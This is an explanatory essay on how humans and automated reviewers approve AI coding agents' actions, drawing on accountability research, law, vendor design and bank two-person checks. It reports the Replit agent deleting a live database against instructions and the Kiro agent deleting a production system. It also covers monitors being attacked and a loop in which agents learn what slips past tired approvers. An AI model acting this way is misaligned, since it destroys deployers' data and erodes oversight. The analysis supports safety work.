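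Accountability may affect people's decisions even when no supervisor is present. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a computer simulation with an automated partner. Half were told to expect an interview afterwards, and half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources with the partner and earned different scores. But they did not differ reliably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether accountability caused the differences.

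In the study most relevant to professional approvers, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would be held accountable. This made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, made fewer errors, but careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may already feel as responsible as they are going to, so an extra warning from an employer might do little.

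Whether accountability helps seems to depend on how it is arranged. In a 1999 review, as Wilkins summarises it, Lerner and Tetlock found the clearest benefits when people learned before deciding that they would have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He said most other forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

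Few approvers work under those conditions. Most know what their manager wants. If the manager asks every morning why the project is late, approving is the easiest decision to defend. Psychologists call this the acceptability heuristic, in which people choose the answer their audience will accept instead of working out the best one. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which advertising staff who had to answer for their decisions sometimes favoured information that suited their key audiences over the most accurate information. A developer who has let the agent run for an hour and then refuses its last step also has to admit that the earlier approvals may have been mistakes.

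Employers can judge approvers by results or by how they decided. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which people who had to explain how they decided generally searched more thoroughly and judged probabilities better than people who answered only for results. One proposed reason is that answering for outcomes they can't fully control puts people under stress, which makes their thinking rigid. An approver judged by results would have to answer for a fault in a file that the screen didn't show, even after checking everything on the screen.

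Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory advantage carries over to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know which process their judges would consider good, so they had to think the problem through. Organisations usually publish the approved procedure, so employees can escape blame by following it, even if it is a poor one. A rule to open every file before approving, for example, would be as easy to satisfy without reading the files as a bonus for opening them. Patil and colleagues also argue that people may respond badly to process rules that imply their employer thinks them lazy or incompetent.

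Holding approvers accountable for both process and results may work better. In the forecasting study *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people held accountable for both were more accurate than those held accountable only for process, and shared knowledge better than those held accountable only for results. However, approvers often don't learn whether they were right, whereas forecasters eventually do.

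A deployer could imitate the favourable conditions fairly cheaply. Each week, someone from outside the project could pick ten decisions at random, from both approvals and refusals, and ask the approver what they looked at and why they decided as they did. The approver would know about the interviews in advance, but not which decisions would come up or which answers the interviewer preferred. Nobody has yet tested such a scheme on people who approve agents' actions.

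### Who took the blame at Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the product. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, and it did not ask for approval before the deletion, so there was no approver to blame. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. The company then separated its agent's development databases from live ones rather than adding a human approval step.

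Amazon blamed a user for an outage at its cloud business, AWS. An AWS service went down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

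Amazon replied that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company blamed "user error, not AI error" and called AI's involvement a coincidence. Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

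An engineer with the same permissions could have made the same change by hand, which supports Amazon's account. But "user error" is a poor description of a permissions problem. Unless the engineer set those permissions, the mistake belonged to whoever did. Docker argues that giving an autonomous agent a human operator's permissions was a structural decision. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Amazon sells the agent and Docker sells tools that can isolate it. Still, Amazon introduced several safeguards after the outage, including compulsory review by a colleague, which suggests that it did not see the outage as only one person's mistake.

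In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that the meeting was a regular weekly one and that only one of the incidents involved AI. It said that a user error had again caused that incident, and that its systems had let the error have "broader impact than it should have".

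According to *Amazon's AI Coding Tool Botched Infrastructure Changes, Triggering Major Outage* (2026), a brief secondhand account, junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Such a rule has a more skilled engineer review the change, which helps if the problem was a lack of skill. It also shields the junior engineer from blame and makes the senior engineer answerable for the actions of an agent they didn't run. Amazon has not published figures on how many bad changes its senior engineers stop.

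These cases are too few to show a general pattern, but they show that the company with the most information about an incident may also have a commercial interest in how the public explains it. An employee at a company that sells agents might reasonably expect the company's official explanation of an incident to favour the product.

### What the law asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on companies more than on individual approvers. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that an overseer can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard its output or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that assigned an untrained clerk with no power to refuse would breach Article 26 even if the clerk tried hard.

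Under the EU AI Act, high-risk uses include hiring and critical infrastructure. An agent that rejects job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that tidies a shop's database would not. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, most of its rules were due to apply in August 2026 and certain high-risk requirements in August 2027 (Jauhiainen, 2025, *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, so a deployer should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

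Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. A company can't avoid the article by adding a token reviewer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators count a reviewer's involvement as meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to reverse the outcome and knows enough to judge all the relevant facts.

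This test depends on how the review is set up as well as on the reviewer. Suppose an agent proposes to refuse a loan, and a queue worker sees only its two-line summary. Even a conscientious worker can't weigh all the relevant data that way, so the decision may still count as solely automated. A lender that expects a regulator to inspect the review process therefore has a reason to improve the screen, but one that expects only a request for paperwork may settle for keeping approvals as evidence of compliance. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* cites an argument by Ruschemeier and Hondrich that the line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls.

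In the United States, an injured outsider could sue the company that used the agent. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe several grounds for such a suit. A company may be liable for negligent selection if it chose an unsuitable agent without reasonable care, and for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor or control the agent reasonably. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the context. Under vicarious liability, it may be liable for what the agent did even if the company itself was careful. Courts developed these doctrines for human employees and contractors, and how far they extend to software is not settled.

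The maker of the agent may also be liable if courts treat the agent as a defective product. Gabison and Xian mention the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost, which favours holding the maker liable. Users are often badly placed to find a defect in an agent and unable to repair it. The same reasoning applies to approvers. A vendor could easily show the number of rows beside every deletion request, while thousands of approvers would each have to look it up.

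These claims help little when the deployer damages only itself. If an online shop's agent deletes the shop's orders and no customer is harmed, no outsider has grounds to sue. The employer's disciplinary rules then determine what happens to the approver.

### Would liability for approvers improve scrutiny?

Jauhiainen argues that holding overseers accountable can make oversight effective, because accountable people perform better and gather and process more information. Experiments support this under some conditions. No published experiment has made approvers of agent actions personally liable and measured their catch rate. The closest field evidence comes from a non-AI setting, a Chinese bank that made individual employees responsible for credit ratings.

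Simple arithmetic shows how liability could help and how it could go wrong. The approver from the beginning of this section loses $5 by refusing a request. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, and that examining a request properly takes $2 worth of effort, catches 80% of harmful requests and never leads the approver to refuse a harmless one. The table gives the approver's average cost per request under three levels of blame.

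| Personal cost of each harmful approval | Approve everything unread | Examine everything | Refuse everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $1.25 | $2.27 | $5.00 |
| $2,000 | $10.00 | $4.02 | $5.00 |
| $5,000 | $25.00 | $7.02 | $5.00 |

At $250 the approver does best to approve everything without reading it, and at $2,000 to examine each request. At $5,000 the approver does best to refuse everything without reading it, because even careful examination misses one harmful request in five and each miss now costs too much. Examination is the best choice only between about $505 and $2,980.

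Better information widens that range. If an examination caught 95% of harmful requests, the upper limit would rise from $2,980 to about $11,900. Without the information they need to recognize harmful requests, approvers mostly respond to stricter liability by refusing, so a deployer that wants to hold them responsible should first provide that information.

One-click refusal removes the bias towards approving, but it can also discourage approvers from examining requests. If refusing costs an approver only $1 and examining costs $2, refusing is always the cheaper of the two. The approver then rubber-stamps requests when a harmful approval would cost less than $200 and refuses everything when it would cost more. A deployer can prevent this by reviewing a sample of refusals as well as approvals, so that approvers also risk blame for blocking good work without reading the request.

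Real approvers don't know these probabilities, and many would examine some requests out of professional pride. Blame is also less predictable than a fixed penalty. An approver who has seen a colleague dismissed over one accident may spend a month treating every request as a threat and then relax. Severe penalties also give people a reason to hide mistakes. An approver who realises an hour later that the archive was incomplete might still be able to restore the orders from a backup, but would have to admit to the approval.

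A deployer could reduce that risk by not punishing mistakes that approvers report promptly, and by penalising only approvers who skipped a check they had the time and access to make. An approver who could not open the archive would then not be at fault, and whoever designed the request would be responsible.

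## How product metrics shape approval

The people who design approval requests have their own targets. Vendors track tasks finished, time between interruptions, and retention, which is the share of customers who keep using the agent. When an approver spends ten minutes checking whether the agent archived the old orders, the agent finishes fewer tasks that day, and none of these metrics goes up if the check saves the orders.

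Approvers rarely see these numbers, but they work with the screens and default settings that the numbers encourage.

### How a metric reaches the approver

Time between interruptions affects approval most directly. Every request interrupts the agent, so the vendor can improve the metric by making the agent ask less often. An agent that guesses what "old orders" means does better on this metric than one that asks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the documentation for Claude Code's approval settings, describes two design choices in auto mode that reduce interruptions. A second model reviews actions in the approver's place, and the mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic called an agent's own pauses an important kind of oversight, and found that Claude Code asked for clarification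 more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The easiest answer to an approval request may also turn off later requests. When Claude presents a plan, the first option approves it and starts auto mode, and the second lets the user review each edit by hand. The prompt for a shell command also offers a "yes" that switches to auto mode, just when the prompt is holding the user up. Users can return to manual approval with one keystroke.

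Some vendors make human approval temporary or let it lapse. Trengo, which makes customer-service software, offers a supervised mode in which a person approves every reply. After 30 days the agent stops drafting replies, and the customer has to switch to full automation or ask for more time. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes an agent that waits five minutes for a person's answer and then continues by default, so not answering has much the same effect as approving.

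A product can be designed to avoid approval requests for reasons other than a metric. Glean's *Run actions without user confirmation* explains that when an agent runs on a timer, nobody is there to confirm its actions, so a request would block the agent.

The link from design to behaviour has the best evidence. Hossain and colleagues showed in an experiment that better screens help people refuse harmful requests. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how an agent's recommendations influenced 50 experienced data analysts. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The trial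 shows how strongly an agent can influence a decision that formally belongs to a person. It doesn't show that people approve bad actions, because both options were defensible.

| Metric | Design choice | Likely effect on the approver | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between interruptions | Software answers most requests | Sees far fewer requests | Vendors' usage figures |
| Tasks finished | A "yes" that also cancels later requests | Approves a whole class of actions at once | Usage figures, but no test of the button itself |
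| Retention | Requests that take little time to answer | Reads less | Indirect |

The retention row is based mostly on a remark by Mitchell and colleagues that early evidence suggests users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A vendor that slowed its approvers down might therefore lose customers, but neither Anthropic's announcement of the new default nor OpenAI's account of Auto-review includes retention figures.

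It is also hard to show that a metric caused a particular design. Vendors openly say they want fewer interruptions, but outsiders can't see how much weight they gave that aim relative to safety or cost.

### The new default in Claude Code

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, users had to turn it on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the existing prompts as "purposefully conservative" and said they prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. It recommended using the new mode in isolated environments.

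On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. Anthropic had stopped charging those users for the extra computing a week earlier. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on individual and Team plans. By late November, according to Anthropic, current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations configured for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, although some were asked once whether to switch.

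Many users had found ways around the prompts before the change. Anthropic reports that 62% had used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% with rules nearly as broad, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python".

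The 62% includes both users who never see a prompt and users who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test command, so the 25% of sessions is a better measure of how often people gave up on approval altogether. The broad rules also matter because a user who has one can keep manual approval on and still never see the most dangerous commands. Auto mode suspends these rules, so it is stricter than the old default for the people who wrote them.

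In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Much of the increase follows from the definition, since each approval request counts as an interruption and auto mode removes most of them. Anthropic could raise the figure further by removing the automated check as well. The figure is a fair measure of how much attention users get back, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's actions were safe.

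### What 25% more pull requests could mean

Anthropic reports that business-plan users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). It doesn't describe the comparison group. If that group is people who kept manual approval, the difference may come from who chose to adopt auto mode rather than from auto mode itself.

Developers who use auto mode may ship more pull requests simply because more of them are experienced. In Anthropic's February analysis, experienced users ran sessions on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. Suppose experienced developers ship ten pull requests a week and newcomers five, whichever mode they use. If half of the auto mode users are experienced, that group averages 7.5. If only a fifth of the other users are experienced, that group averages 6. The auto mode users then ship 25% more, even though the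 mode has no effect. Developers may also have switched on auto mode for a busy month, or because their work consisted of long, routine tasks.

Some of the gain is probably real. Vorwerck quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests in the morning. With manual approval, the agent would have stopped at its first prompt while Zhou slept. But we can't estimate the average developer's gain from one example.

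The staggered change of default offers a better test, because Team accounts switched in August and Enterprise accounts switched later. Anthropic could compare how much each group's output changed in the weeks between. That would remove most of the bias from customers choosing the feature themselves, though the two kinds of customer may differ in other ways. Changing the default for a random half of accounts first would have been better still.

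Even a real increase of 25% might not leave the deployer better off. If a pull request is worth $100, a company that ships 1,250 instead of 1,000 gains $25,000. One more accident like the $50,000 loss of the orders table would cost twice that. Colleagues would also have more pull requests to review.

### Two explanations for removing the prompt

Anthropic says it changed the default because manual approval had stopped working. Users approved nearly every prompt, and the paid testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through. Gusto adopted auto mode because the constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing them entirely. For users who were already bypassing the prompts, the new default adds a check. Users can still review actions carefully. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who leaves auto mode to verify each step by hand when he works on production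 infrastructure.

A less flattering explanation is that removing the prompt looked better on Anthropic's metrics than repairing it would have. Anthropic's study compared the automated check with the existing prompt but not with a better one. A prompt like the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would probably improve safety, but it would take longer to answer, which would make output and working time look worse.

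Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded by giving the check more context for each action. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Human approvers might also benefit from context, such as whether a code repository is public, but Anthropic describes no similar effort to improve what they see.

Zhou started building a fix of this kind at Nuro but dropped it when auto mode came out. In his tool, a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Vorwerck gives no catch rate for the prototype, and Yan's participants were no stricter when software filtered the requests they reviewed.

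The two explanations are compatible. The old prompt caught so little that replacing it was reasonable for most users, but that doesn't show every prompt would have failed. Anthropic could test this by repeating its planted-command study with a redesigned prompt that appears only for the riskiest actions. A company that judges the replacement by time between interruptions has little reason to run that study.

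### Codex and Salesforce

OpenAI built a similar mode, Auto-review, in which a second agent approves or denies Codex's requests to leave its workspace. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 required leaving the workspace and would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7, and only 3 of the denials ended with a question to the user. That is a 240-fold reduction in stops, in line with the "roughly 200x" that OpenAI reports. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's nine, because OpenAI counts stops for approval and Anthropic measures working time.

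OpenAI gives the same justification for Auto-review. Its users were switching to a mode without restrictions, and a sizable minority of people inside the company had allowed every command that begins with "python". OpenAI stresses that Auto-review replaces the reviewer without expanding what the agent may do. It describes Auto-review as a feature that users turn on, whereas Claude Code now starts in auto mode unless users choose otherwise.

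OpenAI measured the usability of Auto-review by how often it accepted requests that users had approved, which treats the users' approvals as correct. If some of those approvals were careless, a reviewer that rightly refused the requests would have scored worse. OpenAI tested safety separately on synthetic cases, and Auto-review caught 90.3% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

Salesforce, which sells customer management software, has a metric that rewards volume even more directly. *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines the unit as one discrete task completed by an agent, which can be as small as processing a prompt or using a tool. Salesforce has listed a total of 2.4 billion units, up 57% in a quarter, among its company highlights. By this definition, an agent that changes the wrong customer's record and then changes it back could produce more units than one that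 updates the right record the first time.

Salesforce's approval settings are nevertheless fairly cautious. According to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*, the company's workplace agent changes a record only after the user confirms, and administrators can stop it from changing records at all. The agent doesn't check whether the user has permission to make the change until the user has confirmed it. Salesforce's coding agent has automatic approval of changes off by default, according to *Permissions and Safety*. Even when a user turns it on, deletions normally need a person's approval, although the product has a "Bypass (trust all)" mode.

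A volume metric doesn't force a vendor to remove approvals. Salesforce's customers may insist on control over their records. Confirmations may also lower the metric very little, because the agent's steps before the user answers can still count toward it.

### Careless approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues see these choices as part of a wider pattern. They argue that developers judge agents mostly by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as separate from the quality of the system. The agent then presents its work in whatever form suits its own processing, and the approver has to keep up. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give an overseer's need to pay attention and understand the same importance as the agent's capability.

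They also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse with each new version. A tired approver accepts a request because the explanation reads fluently, and the developer's system records the approval as a success. Training on such records teaches the next version to produce more of what tired approvers accept, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Approvers then have less reason to look closely, and their quicker approvals go back into training. This can happen without any developer intending it.

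Parts of this loop are well established. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and people tend to prefer models that agree with them. But Mitchell and colleagues call the whole loop "potential" and give no example of a deployed agent in which approval clicks had this effect. Automatic approval would weaken the loop by leaving fewer human clicks to train on. It could also start a similar loop, in which the agent learns what gets past the reviewing model. OpenAI watches for attempts to get past that model and stops the agent after repeated denials.

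Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about how people approve an agent's actions.

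Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but won't solve the problem on their own. People seldom read explanations closely, a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust, and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. They also disagree with those who expect well-aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such agents and training on users' preferences may reward the agreeable, confident output that weakens scrutiny.

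Anthropic's results raise the harder objection that separate software may check better than the person does. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks only for properties that require no judgement. Deciding whether an action goes beyond what the user wanted does require judgement, and Anthropic's check still missed some real cases of this. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for requests that depend on what the user intended, and weaker for commands that are dangerous no matter who asked for them.

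### What a deployer could measure instead

Deployers don't have to adopt the vendor's metrics. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) suggests tracking time between interventions alongside review time per accepted change, rework, and defects that escape review. Osmani also warns against treating an agent's autonomy as a status symbol, a risk that grows when employers set targets for AI use. Mitchell and colleagues propose several measures of the approver's attention. All of these measures can mislead once people have a reason to improve them.

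| Measure | Possible warning sign | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time, relative to the complexity of the request | Approvers no longer slow down for difficult requests | Leave the request open while doing something else |
| Refusal rate over a shift | Refusals fall as the approver tires | Refuse a few harmless requests late in the day |
| Requests for more evidence | Approvers ask no more questions when the stakes rise | Open files without reading them |
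| Catch rate on planted test items | Approvers miss faults they should see | Warn colleagues about the tests, or refuse anything unusual |
| Audits of past decisions | An independent reviewer would reverse many of them | Choose a lenient auditor |
| Rework and later defects | More accepted work needs repair | Record repairs as new tasks, or leave defects unreported |

Some warning signs of inattention can have benign causes, even when nobody is gaming them. Refusals may fall because the agent has improved, and reviews may speed up because the approver has learned what to look for. Deployers can use planted test items to distinguish these causes from inattention, provided they also count how many harmless requests the approver refuses.

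Monitoring approvers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers may reuse the data in performance reviews. Approvers who expect this will pay attention to their scores as well as to the requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed test item with a break, a change of task or retraining. This gives approvers less reason to hide mistakes than a penalty would, but also less reward for careful work.

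The most useful figure for comparing approval systems would be the number of harmful actions that ran per 1,000 tasks, whether a person, a program or nobody approved them. A vendor can't improve that figure just by moving requests from the approver to software. A manager could still lower it by splitting the same work into smaller tasks or by not looking for harm, so the deployer should fix the definition of a task in advance and have someone outside the project audit a random sample of all the agent's actions, including those that never produced an approval request.

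## What two-person checks in banks show

Banks used maker-checker, the rule that one person prepares a transaction and another approves it, long before anyone used AI agents. In 1997 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended that regulators confirm a bank will follow this rule before licensing the bank.

The rule is meant to catch mistakes, such as an extra zero in a payment, and to prevent fraud. An employee who enters a payment but needs a colleague to approve it has to recruit or deceive that colleague in order to steal. Dividing the work this way is called separation of duties.

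Even a careless checker deters some fraud, because a thief can't be sure the colleague will be careless that day. But such a checker gives no protection against honest mistakes, because people don't know they are making them.

### What loan officers propose when someone will check

Bank loans are useful for studying these checks because the bank eventually learns which loans were bad. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks gave to small businesses. Software calculated part of each rating from the client's accounts. The loan officer then answered seven questions about the client's management and prospects, and could override the result by filing a reason. Final ratings ran from 1 to 8, with 8 the safest.

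For 8,188 of the ratings, a credit officer had to approve the proposal and could change it. The loan officers knew in advance which ratings these would be. Their pay and promotion depended partly on how much they lent, while the credit officers' did not.

Loan officers proposed ratings an average of about 0.2 notches higher when they knew someone would check them. Credit officers then lowered the proposals by an average of 0.12 notches, so on average, checked ratings ended up slightly more generous than they would have been without a check.

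Loan officers could raise a rating by overriding it or by answering the seven questions more favorably. Credit officers reversed about one in six notches that came from an override, but their corrections had no reliable relation to the answers. An override is easy to spot and comes with a written reason, while a claim that a client's management is "above average" is hard to dispute from another office. Experienced loan officers inflated ratings about as much as inexperienced ones, but they relied more on the questions and less on overrides, apparently because they had learned that credit officers were more likely to correct those.

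A wish to lend more can't fully explain the difference, because officers whose ratings nobody checked could have inflated them freely. Brown and colleagues favour a theory in which people exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Another possibility is that an officer with sole authority expects to take sole responsibility.

Most of these banks checked either nearly all their ratings or nearly none, so the comparison may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. At the one bank with a substantial mix of checked and unchecked ratings, the difference was only 0.09 notches after allowing for officers' experience, and could be due to chance.

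Two of the banks also supplied data on defaults. Clients whose ratings the loan officer had raised were less likely to default than others with similar accounts, whether or not anyone checked the rating. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relation to default, but with only 161 defaults, a small benefit may have gone undetected.

### A checker with different incentives

A second study found a much larger benefit from checking. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) analysed 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank. Loan officers could approve safer applications themselves, but riskier ones also needed a risk manager's approval. The bank paid loan officers by volume and risk managers a fixed salary. When too many loans defaulted, the bank blamed risk management.

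From May 2009, for loans worth 90 to 100% of the property's value, loan officers could approve applicants rated 5 or better on their own, but a risk manager had to approve those rated 6 to 8. Within two years, 2.5% of borrowers rated 6 defaulted, compared with 4.4% of those rated 5, even though a rating of 6 indicates higher risk. Before May 2009, when the bank did not require a risk manager's approval for applicants rated 6, there was no such drop in defaults between ratings 5 and 6. Berg estimates that the risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half.

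The risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they saw. Refusing the other 20% at random would not have lowered the default rate among the accepted loans, so the managers must have been fairly good at picking out the bad ones. In one example, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, but their application included no money for the work. Unlike the risk manager, the loan officer had a reason to overlook this.

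Berg also argues that the refused loans would have lost money. He puts their two-year default rate at 15%, although his own formula gives 10%. If the bank recovered about 69% of each defaulted loan, defaults at the 10% rate would have cost it roughly 1.5% a year. That still exceeds the loans' margin of about 1%, but by less than it would at 15%.

Berg attributes the benefit to the opposing incentives of the two employees. But every risk manager had the same kind of contract, so the study can't show how well a second person also paid by volume would have done. He found that the benefit was the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, which makes it less likely that the benefit came from risk managers knowing more.

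The Swiss credit officers had incentives similar to those of Berg's risk managers, so incentives alone don't explain why the results differ. Brown and colleagues measured whether corrections made a rating more accurate, while Berg measured whether approved loans defaulted less. The reviewers also had different information. A risk manager could see the missing refurbishment money in the income statement and the property appraisal. Much of the important information about a small business was the loan officer's personal impression of its owner, which a credit officer could not check.

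### When software is the only check

Some banks have replaced the human checker with a scoring program. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a bank where a program accepted or rejected each one using only information such as income and debts. Loan officers could not overrule the program, but they could change the information and resubmit the application. Their bonus depended on the loans they made, not on whether customers repaid, and the bank ranked them every week.

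In one case, an officer entered a customer's debts as €23,000 and income as €1,900 a month, and the program rejected the loan. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then corrected the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail, changed them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

Officers made more attempts when the first one fell just short of the cut-off. When the bank moved the cut-off, the extra attempts moved with it. Some of the changes must have been honest corrections, but loans that took more attempts defaulted more often. A one-standard-deviation increase in attempts was associated with a 10 to 15% rise in the default rate. Defaults were also more common when the attempts came in quick succession, which left little time to find better information.

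The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. One risk-management system stored the earlier ones, but the bank had rarely used it and most loan officers didn't know it existed. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

Another bank ran a direct test by switching some loan officers from a fixed salary to volume pay. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) report that these officers made 31% more loans and that the default rate rose by 28%. The officers' recommendations carried more weight in the bank's decisions but were no more informative than before.

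### Successors and named individuals

A bank can also get more honest reports by arranging for someone else to take over the work. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina that recommended moving each business client to a new loan officer after three years. Every month, the officer rated the client's risk from 1 (lowest) to 5. An officer who had recommended lending to a client had a reason to hide that client's problems, which reflected badly on the recommendation.

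By the end of an officer's second year with a client, clients rated 2 (the second-safest rating) were no more likely to default than clients rated 1 (the safest), after accounting for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, clients rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The same improvement appeared when the handover did not happen that year, so expecting a successor was enough to improve the ratings. Computer-generated ratings based on the clients' accounts did not show this pattern.

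The effects on officers' careers may explain why. An officer who downgraded a client in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer clients. If the successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. The successor lost nothing by reporting bad news in the first six months, since the loan had been another officer's decision. The prospect of rotation made no difference among the oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had less need to prove themselves.

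When a loan officer is rotated, the bank loses some of that officer's knowledge of the client. Long acquaintance between colleagues may even help. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that ratings at a large Chinese state bank predicted defaults better when the loan officer and the branch president who approved the loan had worked together longer. They recognised that such pairs might also collude. Their finding is compatible with the Argentine result, because the Argentine bank separated officers from their clients, while the Chinese pairs were colleagues.

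The Chinese bank had also changed who was responsible for ratings. Until 2002, a group of loan officers produced each rating. After a reform in 2002 and 2003, individual officers were responsible, and the bank could hold them liable for bad loans caused by inaccurate or biased ratings. The ratings then predicted defaults better, and the bank relied on them more when it set interest rates.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make one person responsible for each decision. But the reform gave officers more authority and more liability at the same time, so either could have caused the improvement. Chinese banking was also changing quickly after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Qian and colleagues controlled for local competition between banks, but they had no comparison group of branches outside the reform.

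### Three mistakes at Citigroup

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025). Four small payments to an account in Brazil had become stuck after a sanctions check, so the bank's technology staff told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official checked the transaction and also missed the error.

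A third employee found the error 90 minutes after the credit went through, by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank. The bank said that other controls would have stopped any outgoing payment.

The amount was more than 500 times Citigroup's market value of about $150 billion, a figure given for comparison in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025). Anyone who read the number should have refused it, and a simple upper limit in the software would have blocked it. The person who caught the error was looking at account balances, not checking the transaction. The balances were independent evidence because they were wrong regardless of what the screen looked like.

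Citigroup had ten such near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and thirteen in 2023, according to Gandel and Franklin. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody can calculate how often checkers across the industry catch these errors. Successful checks are even harder to count, because newspapers have no incident to report when a checker spots an extra zero and sends the form back.

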